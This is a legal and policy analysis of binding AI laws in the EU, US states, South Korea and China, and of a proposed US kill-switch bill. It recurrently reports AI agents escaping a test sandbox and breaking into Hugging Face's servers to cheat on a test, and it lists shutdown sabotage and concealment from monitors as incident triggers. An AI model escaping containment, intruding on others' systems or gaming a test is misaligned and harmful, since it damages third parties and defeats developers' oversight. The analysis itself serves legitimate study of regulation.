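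As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

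OpenAI may also have broken the Act's reporting rules. In May 2026, its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required, and that Brussels has acknowledged this. A missing report is a better test of the law than a debate about the right level of risk, because whether a company filed a report is a question of fact. But this incident and the Hugging Face break-in in July both happened before the Commission had its enforcement powers, and OpenAI may argue that the Commission cannot fine it for earlier conduct.

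### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The strongest defence for both companies is that the Act exempts research. Article 2(8), quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The privacy association IAPP notes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

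The Commission reads the law differently. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Other parts of the Act support this view. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, providers of systemic-risk models must deal with risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before training has finished. These provisions would achieve little if the law did not apply to a model until its release. The companies could answer that a provider need only have dealt with the risks of development by the time it releases a model, and that a model it never releases creates no duty.

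The law is somewhat clearer about models that companies use internally. A company can normally use a model for minor internal purposes without placing it on the market, but that exception does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* concludes that deploying a system inside the company triggers the Act, while testing and experiments before deployment do not in themselves. On this reading, the Act covers a laboratory that uses an unreleased frontier model to write its production software, but may not cover one that only tests how well the model can hack.

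The Act might also apply because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world, but the company intended them to stay inside a sandbox. The Act may therefore cover a planned real-world trial but not an accidental one, though that would be a strange result.

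In the Hugging Face case, whether the exemption applies could depend largely on which model did what. It best fits the research model, which OpenAI never planned to release. If GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI can hardly describe testing it as activity before release.

On balance, the companies' reading fits the wording of the exemption better, but the Commission's is closer to the purpose of the law, because the companies' reading would let a developer avoid the strictest duties by keeping its most dangerous model to itself. The Commission's guidelines do not settle the matter, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

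The Commission may be able to avoid the question by checking whether companies have kept the commitments they made in the Code, an approach Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares. By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if the risks were no longer acceptable. The Commission could ask whether they did this for the models they already sell in Europe, which the research exemption does not cover.

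### What the Digital Omnibus postponed and added

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, left the duties for systemic-risk models in place. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that the Act defines by use. The rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI used as a safety component in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

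The amendment also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers systems meant to produce such material, and systems that can readily produce it and lack reasonable safeguards.

More important for frontier developers, the AI Office gained sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. For these systems, it can enter and seal business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate or to correct a violation. For the company with €40 billion in turnover, that is about €5.5 million a day, and the penalties would take about seven months to add up to the maximum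 one-off fine. These new powers cover finished systems, so they do not obviously apply to a model in a test environment.

### The objections

Critics say the Act costs too much, and the EU partly conceded the point when it postponed the high-risk rules. The complaint is weaker for systemic-risk models. A company that can afford to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations can usually afford a compliance team, and a serious developer would do much of the required testing anyway. Smaller developers that build frontier models cheaply have a better case, although they can ask the Commission to release them from the stricter duties.

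Delay is a more serious problem. The Commission gained its enforcement powers three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and four months later it was still assessing replies. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but not enough resources, expertise or political backing. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the usual budget process. Fair procedure also causes some of the delay. A regulator that could remove a product without a hearing would act faster but make more mistakes.

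The Act is vague enough that it could cover too much or too little. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish models or code alongside their papers could be liable, even though the EU meant to leave science alone. But a company whose AI agents hacked a stranger might be exempt. Defenders can reply that broad duties stay relevant longer than detailed ones, and that the Code can supply the detail and be updated more quickly than the Act. That works if companies follow the Code, but a court would still have to decide a dispute on the wording of the Act.

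The hardest objection to answer is that most frontier development happens outside Europe. The AI Office can inspect offices in the EU, but not a data centre in Texas, and a developer that stays out of the European market has no duties under the Act. For developers that do sell there, the duties apply to the model itself, so a company that secures and tests a model to sell it in Europe also makes the copies it sells elsewhere safer. This influence lasts only while companies find the European market worth the effort of complying, and a company racing to automate its own research may not need European customers for its best model.

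### Whether the Act contains an off-switch

The Act's nearest equivalent to an off-switch is the power to have a model withdrawn or recalled. This could remove a dangerous model from sale across the EU's 27 countries, which no voluntary code can do. But the developer could keep running the model in its own laboratory, selling it outside the EU and training its successor. A recall would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model either. Pandit warns that a company can say it has shut one model down while it moves to another.

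Withdrawal is also poorly suited to an emergency. The Commission can skip the optional dialogue, but it still has to build a case, and the provider has to carry out the order. If the provider refuses, the penalty under the Act is a fine. Pandit suggests that regulators could instead require a company to restrict its models' internet access until it has fixed a safety problem. That order would have been more useful in July, but the Commission would first have had to evaluate the model and show that the law applied to it.

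Article 14 of the Act, which mentions a stop button, requires high-risk systems to let the person overseeing them stop them safely. It covers AI that screens job applicants, for example, but not a frontier model as such. The Omnibus postponed this requirement, among others, until at least December 2027.

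## Binding AI laws outside the European Union

Most binding AI laws outside the EU require frontier developers to disclose what they are doing but let them decide whether to proceed. The US Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have. South Korea and China let officials order a company to stop, although neither country designed that power for a frontier model that escapes its developer's control.

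| Law | Whom it covers | What it demands | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation | Nobody |
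| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Nearly the same companies | Much the same, plus registration and a fee | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Nobody on safety grounds, but large developers may not operate unregistered |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Nearly the same companies | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Nobody |
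| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force since 22 January 2026) | For the safety duties, models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Assess and reduce risks; monitor incidents; report to the science ministry | None fixed | 30 million won (about $20,000) | The science ministry, after finding a violation |
| China, rules on generative AI, labelling and cybersecurity | AI services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever their compute | Security assessment and filing before launch for many services; labels on AI-generated content | As little as one hour for serious cybersecurity incidents | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Cybersecurity Law | Regulators can suspend or block a service |

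### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a compute threshold ten times as high as the EU's. The 16,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 181 days to reach it, rather than 18. The threshold counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

California's SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. But the company decides what to do about each subject. A committee analysis for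 the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards and required only that developers disclose what they do.

The company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise to pause training would therefore be enforceable only while it remained in the framework, and the company could remove the promise when it became inconvenient.

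Other parts of the law are stricter. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has some of the same duties but faces no fine under the clause for ignoring them.

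### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but most kinds of incident qualify only after somebody has been hurt. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A cyberattack by a model acting on its own counts if it causes catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in actual harm.

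One category of reportable incident does not require harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this exemption covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exemption may not apply, because ExploitGym tested whether agents could break into assigned software, not whether they would deceive their developer. A prosecutor would still have to show that the agents had used deception and that the risk of catastrophe had risen, both of which would be difficult.

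Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill by Wiener in 2024. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would change SB 53's approach. The state rather than the companies would set minimum standards, independent testers would check models during training as well as at release, and companies would have to report more kinds of incident. They also include a power to order emergency shutdowns. None of these recommendations is law yet, but Newsom has signed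 two narrower bills. One creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law, but amendments brought the two closer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor*, 2026). The amended version adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents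 but has no audit requirement or whistleblower protection (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

New York has a rule that resembles a licence. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, large developers may not develop, deploy or run a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure and paid their share of the cost of oversight. The disclosure, which they must renew every two years, covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer can comply without showing that its model is safe. However, a legislature could later turn the rule into a real licence by adding safety conditions.

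Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, with a 52–5 vote in the state senate. It is the first US law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act (*Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026)). This could expose a company that ignores its own framework, but it is less useful against a company whose framework requires little.

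Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. A developer is unlikely to give up that much business, or to run a separate safety programme for the rest of the country. The laws may therefore affect how developers work across the United States, at least where they require more than companies already do.

### The largest state fine against a leading company's revenue

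Alphabet, the parent company of Google, had revenue of a little over $400 billion in 2025. The largest fine for a single violation under the three state laws is the $3 million that New York and Illinois can seek for a repeat violation:

$3 million ÷ $400 billion = 0.00075%

Alphabet takes in $3 million, the maximum state fine for a repeat violation, about every four minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $12 billion for Alphabet, and a state would have to prove 4,000 repeat violations to fine it as much. Even the $30 million fine in New York's original law would have equaled only 40 minutes of Alphabet's revenue. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, or about two days' sales, so the fines are largest, relative to revenue, for the smallest companies that the laws treat as large.

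Few frontier developers would delay a major model to avoid a $3 million fine, even if they were certain to be caught. A proven violation could cost them more in lost customers and shareholder lawsuits, but those costs depend on how others react, much as they do when a company breaks a voluntary promise.

### California's case against OpenAI

As far as outsiders can tell, California has not fined anyone under SB 53. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, but he relied on older laws. The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

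Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The complaint calls the attack a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

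The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it names. It would take 400 of these penalties to equal the maximum fine for one breach of SB 53. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders it seeks could matter more than the money, because a judge who found a public nuisance could order OpenAI to stop the practices that caused it. A general law may therefore give California a power that its AI law lacks. But the state sued four months after the attack, and it will have to persuade a court that poorly contained software tests are a public nuisance.

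### Whether Washington can displace the state laws

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides (or "pre-empts") conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state laws by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so with a regulation that a statute authorises. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

President Trump has used less direct means against state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state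 law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

EPIC has the stronger argument about the executive order. The FTC's theory is harder to judge because courts sometimes find that a state law conflicts with a federal scheme. But the courts would look at the underlying statute, and the FTC's general ban on deceptive practices is an uncertain basis for overriding a duty to publish accurate safety information.

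Federal pressure may lead states to change their AI laws even without a court victory. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already postponed the original law because of opposition within the state, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

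Congress has the clearest power to settle the dispute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what the three state laws require. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, so a suit like Bonta's would probably survive.

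In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any rule more protective than the federal one. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, which an ordinary pre-emption clause could override. A floor can be hard to apply when a state law is stricter in some ways and looser in others, because somebody would have to decide which law protects people more.

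Supporters of pre-emption argue that AI is a national market and that developers should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. This argument is weaker for frontier models, because the three states copied one another's laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common regulatory model. Some differences remain, such as Illinois's audits, but frontier developers are large enough to manage them. The case for pre-emption would be stronger if many more states legislated and their rules conflicted.

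In early December 2026, no federal statute pre-empted the state laws. California's SB 53 was in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect within weeks. Democrats were due to take control of the House in January, but a federal bill would still need to pass the Senate and either be signed by the president or survive a veto. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets the state accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own.

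### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers much more than frontier models, including the labelling of AI-generated content and the use of AI in sensitive areas such as health care. Its main safety duties apply to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use advanced technology, and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the science ministry said that no model in service met all three criteria. The duties can apply to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users, and the largest foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country.

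The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. This power is broader than any in the three US state laws, but the maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, equal to two seconds of Alphabet's revenue. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, to give companies time to adapt, after Korean start-ups complained that they were not ready. For now, compliance therefore depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

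### China's rules

China has no single AI law. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this gives officials a say before most major chatbots launch. By spring 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had listed more than 300 services that had completed filing.

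The assessment is mostly about content. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, privacy violations and false information. Providers must test their models on at least 2,000 questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. A model could pass this test and still be able to break out of a sandbox. The Measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, which leaves a gap like the disputed one in the EU's AI Act.

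Since September 2025, providers in China have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mention AI risk monitoring for the first time and raise the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for failures with especially serious consequences. Fines under the separate personal-data law can reach 5% of annual turnover. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators must do so within four hours. These deadlines are far shorter than California's, but they would not cover a model that deceives its developer without causing a cybersecurity incident.

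China also enforces its rules more actively than the US states do. In a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the Cyberspace Administration reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can suspend a service that refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one, and can have foreign services blocked. Officials could use these powers quickly in an emergency. But they also use them for political censorship, and suspending a public service does not necessarily stop its developer from training the next model.

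### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members. At the end of 2025, none of its signatories had ratified it.

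Ratification would commit countries to protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments use AI. Each country can either apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from companies in some other way. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. It has no compute threshold, no inspections of data centres and no fines.

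One clause requires each country to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But each country makes that judgement itself, and the clause concerns uses of AI rather than the training of more capable models.

### Whether transparency is a sound first step

Supporters of SB 53 argue that legislators do not yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments risk locking in bad policies if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. It proposes letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence and giving public bodies the means to check it. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying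 narrow* adds that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and ties rules to demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones.

The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports this argument. The legislators who wrote SB 53 in 2025 were thinking of mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and did not foresee agents breaking into another company to cheat on a test. A detailed technical standard from the same year might not have covered it either, and would probably have been harder to replace. Disclosure laws also give voluntary frameworks some legal force, since a company that ignores its published framework can now be fined.

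But the incident also shows SB 53 failing to produce evidence, which is what its supporters value most. If the complaint is right, OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times, and the state learned of it through an investigation rather than the reporting system. The law also keeps individual incident reports out of public records. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries, but these may be too general to help other developers fix the same weakness. Legislators could solve much of this by requiring companies to report near misses.

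Critics mainly object that the company still decides whether to proceed, and better reporting would not change that. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can attack computer networks without help. Under SB 53, it must follow its own framework and publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases the model. SB 53 permits the release if the framework does, and the company can amend a framework that stands in the way. This is a realistic concern, given the Future of Life Institute's finding, cited by KQED, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

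Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a partial answer. They also want stronger independent evaluation, fuller incident reports and a response to AI that automates its own development. They and their critics disagree largely about how much time there is to learn from disclosure before governments need the power to intervene. Legislators can use evidence from early failures to write better rules if those failures are limited and recoverable, as the Hugging Face break-in was. But a report due 15 days after the first serious loss of control would come too late if that loss were irreversible.

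## Giving a government the power to shut an AI system down

Congress has never passed a law that lets officials shut down an AI model because it is dangerous. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law instead, and Anthropic's two most powerful models went offline within hours. Several bills would give officials a dedicated shutdown power. Their drafters have to settle who can order a shutdown, what the order shuts off, what triggers it, who reviews it and how service resumes. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls lawmakers' answers so far "dangerously unclear". The most detailed bill is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026.

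### The export order of June 2026

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the practical effect a global kill switch.

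The government acted on a report that a tester had got around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out. The government lifted the ban after several weeks, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

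The legal basis was plausible but awkward. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. But people who use a model online never receive its weights, and export law has not traditionally covered remote use of software. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered it. One could argue that a model's dangerous outputs are themselves controlled technology, but according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter named the models and no particular outputs.

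An export order is also a poor way to stop a model that is out of control. It applies to foreign nationals, so a company with better records could have kept serving Americans, and its American staff could have kept running the model internally. The episode shows that a company can cut off its customers quickly, but shutting down every internal copy is much harder, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in.

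### What other emergency laws and the courts can do

Older emergency laws fit even less well. The Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities during a war or threat of war, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in response to a foreign threat. Neither law's drafters had in mind an American company's model misbehaving on the company's own servers in peacetime.

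Courts can order a company to stop harmful conduct, and several plaintiffs have asked them to. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack seeks orders against OpenAI's testing practices. Florida's attorney general and the consumer group Public Citizen went further in 2026 and asked courts to block development itself. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed their suit in San Francisco in November against five developers, under California's laws against unfair business practices. The nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

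A judge can act within a day. But to get an urgent order, plaintiffs normally have to show that serious and irreparable harm is likely, and experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Courts also seem more willing to order a company to fix a particular test environment than to halt a field of research. A court has to wait for someone to sue, and its order binds only the parties and those working with them.

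### Which companies and models the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the decision to shut a system down to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The agency knows how to respond to computer break-ins and protect power grids, but Commerce has more experience testing frontier models, so much would depend on how seriously Homeland Security took the consultation.

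The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. A company has duties under the bill if it runs a covered system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that build their own products on a covered system can have these duties too. An interviewee in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold.

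To compare the cost test with the compute thresholds in other laws, divide the budget by the rental price of a chip:

operations at the threshold = ($100 million ÷ price per chip-hour) × operations per chip-hour

The chip in the earlier example performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. If it rents for $3 an hour, $100 million buys 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly five times the EU's threshold and about half of California's. The 2024 model in that example would have cost $75 million and fallen below the bill's threshold. If the price of computing halved, $100 million would buy twice as many operations. The test therefore loosens as chips improve, while better algorithms reduce the compute required for a dangerous model. The secretary could correct for this when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after that.

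Read literally, the revenue test requires the $500 million to come from the covered system itself. A model launched this year would not meet it because the model earned nothing last year, and neither would a model that the company never releases, because it earns nothing. A court might instead add up the revenue from all of a company's covered systems, which is probably what the sponsors meant, but the bill should say so. A developer that only publishes weights for download also seems to fall outside the bill, and it could not switch off copies that others had downloaded.

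### What a shutdown order can require

The bill would require covered companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut it down entirely. It also calls for the secretary, when writing the detailed rules, to consider graduated measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

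A made-up example shows why the lighter measures matter. Suppose a full shutdown costs customers $50 million and prevents $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. Shutting it down is better than doing nothing if the chance of danger is above 5%. Now suppose disabling the model's internet access prevents 80% of the harm at a tenth of the cost. This is worth doing once the chance exceeds about 0.6%, and a full shutdown is better only above 22.5%. An official who could only order a full shutdown would have to wait for much stronger evidence or accept many costly false alarms.

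Any order must be proportionate to the incident. A company that receives one must preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users how the order affects them as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The secretary must then verify compliance by inspection or other means. The bill doesn't mention training. Its list of possible actions is open-ended, so officials might try to stop a training run, but the company could object that the bill deals with systems already in operation.

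### What can trigger an order

The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
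- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The House bill sets a much lower threshold for harm than California's SB 53, and three of its four triggers require no harm, so the government could issue an order before anyone gets hurt.

The bill would let the secretary give orders only after an incident has happened. When the sponsors announced it, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill's text mentions credible risk only in the passage about the tools a company should have.

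The announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack and the trouble over Fable and Mythos. It is doubtful that the bill would address either, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the report that prompted the June order came from a tester.

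### When an order could have stopped the Hugging Face attack

Suppose the bill had been in force in the spring of 2026 and a court counted OpenAI's unreleased research model as a covered system. OpenAI would first argue that its agents were taking a test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that another company's servers are not one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the phrase fits ExploitGym exactly.

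The government would have had a better case in May, because the agents that first reached the internet that month were in training, which isn't testing in the ordinary sense of the word. If they had got around restrictions to pursue a goal that OpenAI did not intend, the secretary could have acted more than six weeks before the attack.

The secretary would first have had to learn of the attack. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If those 15 days had begun with the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. The staff on call on 27 June saw no reason to stop the run, so they would probably not have reported it to the government. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Realistically, the secretary could have issued the first order on 20 or 21 July,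 a week after the break-in ended.

An order that late could still have helped, because OpenAI overlooked one version of the research model until 29 July and the inspection that the bill requires might have found it sooner. But to prevent the attack, the bill would need a shorter deadline for reporting suspicious events, a narrower exclusion for tests and a power to impose light restrictions when there is evidence of a credible risk. One such restriction, cutting the agents' access to the internet in late June, would have been a small burden on OpenAI.

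### Review, penalties and the way back

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

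Letting the government act first and hear objections later is not unusual in an emergency. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials immediately halt dangerous surface mining, with a prompt hearing afterwards. The weakness of the bill's procedure is that the official who gave the order also conducts the first review. A company that lost that review could be without its main product for months while it waited for a court's judgment.

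The bill also does not say how long an order lasts or what a company must show to restart its model. Preserving the weights makes a restart technically possible, but no one has a duty to allow it. Drafters could adapt the rule for restraining orders that federal judges issue without hearing the other side, which normally expire within 14 days unless the judge extends them. A shutdown order could likewise expire unless the government persuaded a judge that the danger remained. The bill could also let a company resume in stages, for example starting with internal tests before customers regain access.

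Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For Alphabet, $20 million is about 1.8% of a day's revenue. For a company with $500 million a year in revenue, it is more than 14 days' revenue. The secretary can impose these fines only after a hearing, but can also ask the attorney general to sue, even before a violation occurs. A court order would probably worry a large developer more than the daily fine, because executives who defy a judge risk punishment for contempt.

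### The rival bills

Other members of Congress would give the power to someone else, use it earlier or avoid a stop power altogether.

| Proposal | Main mechanism | When it would apply | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
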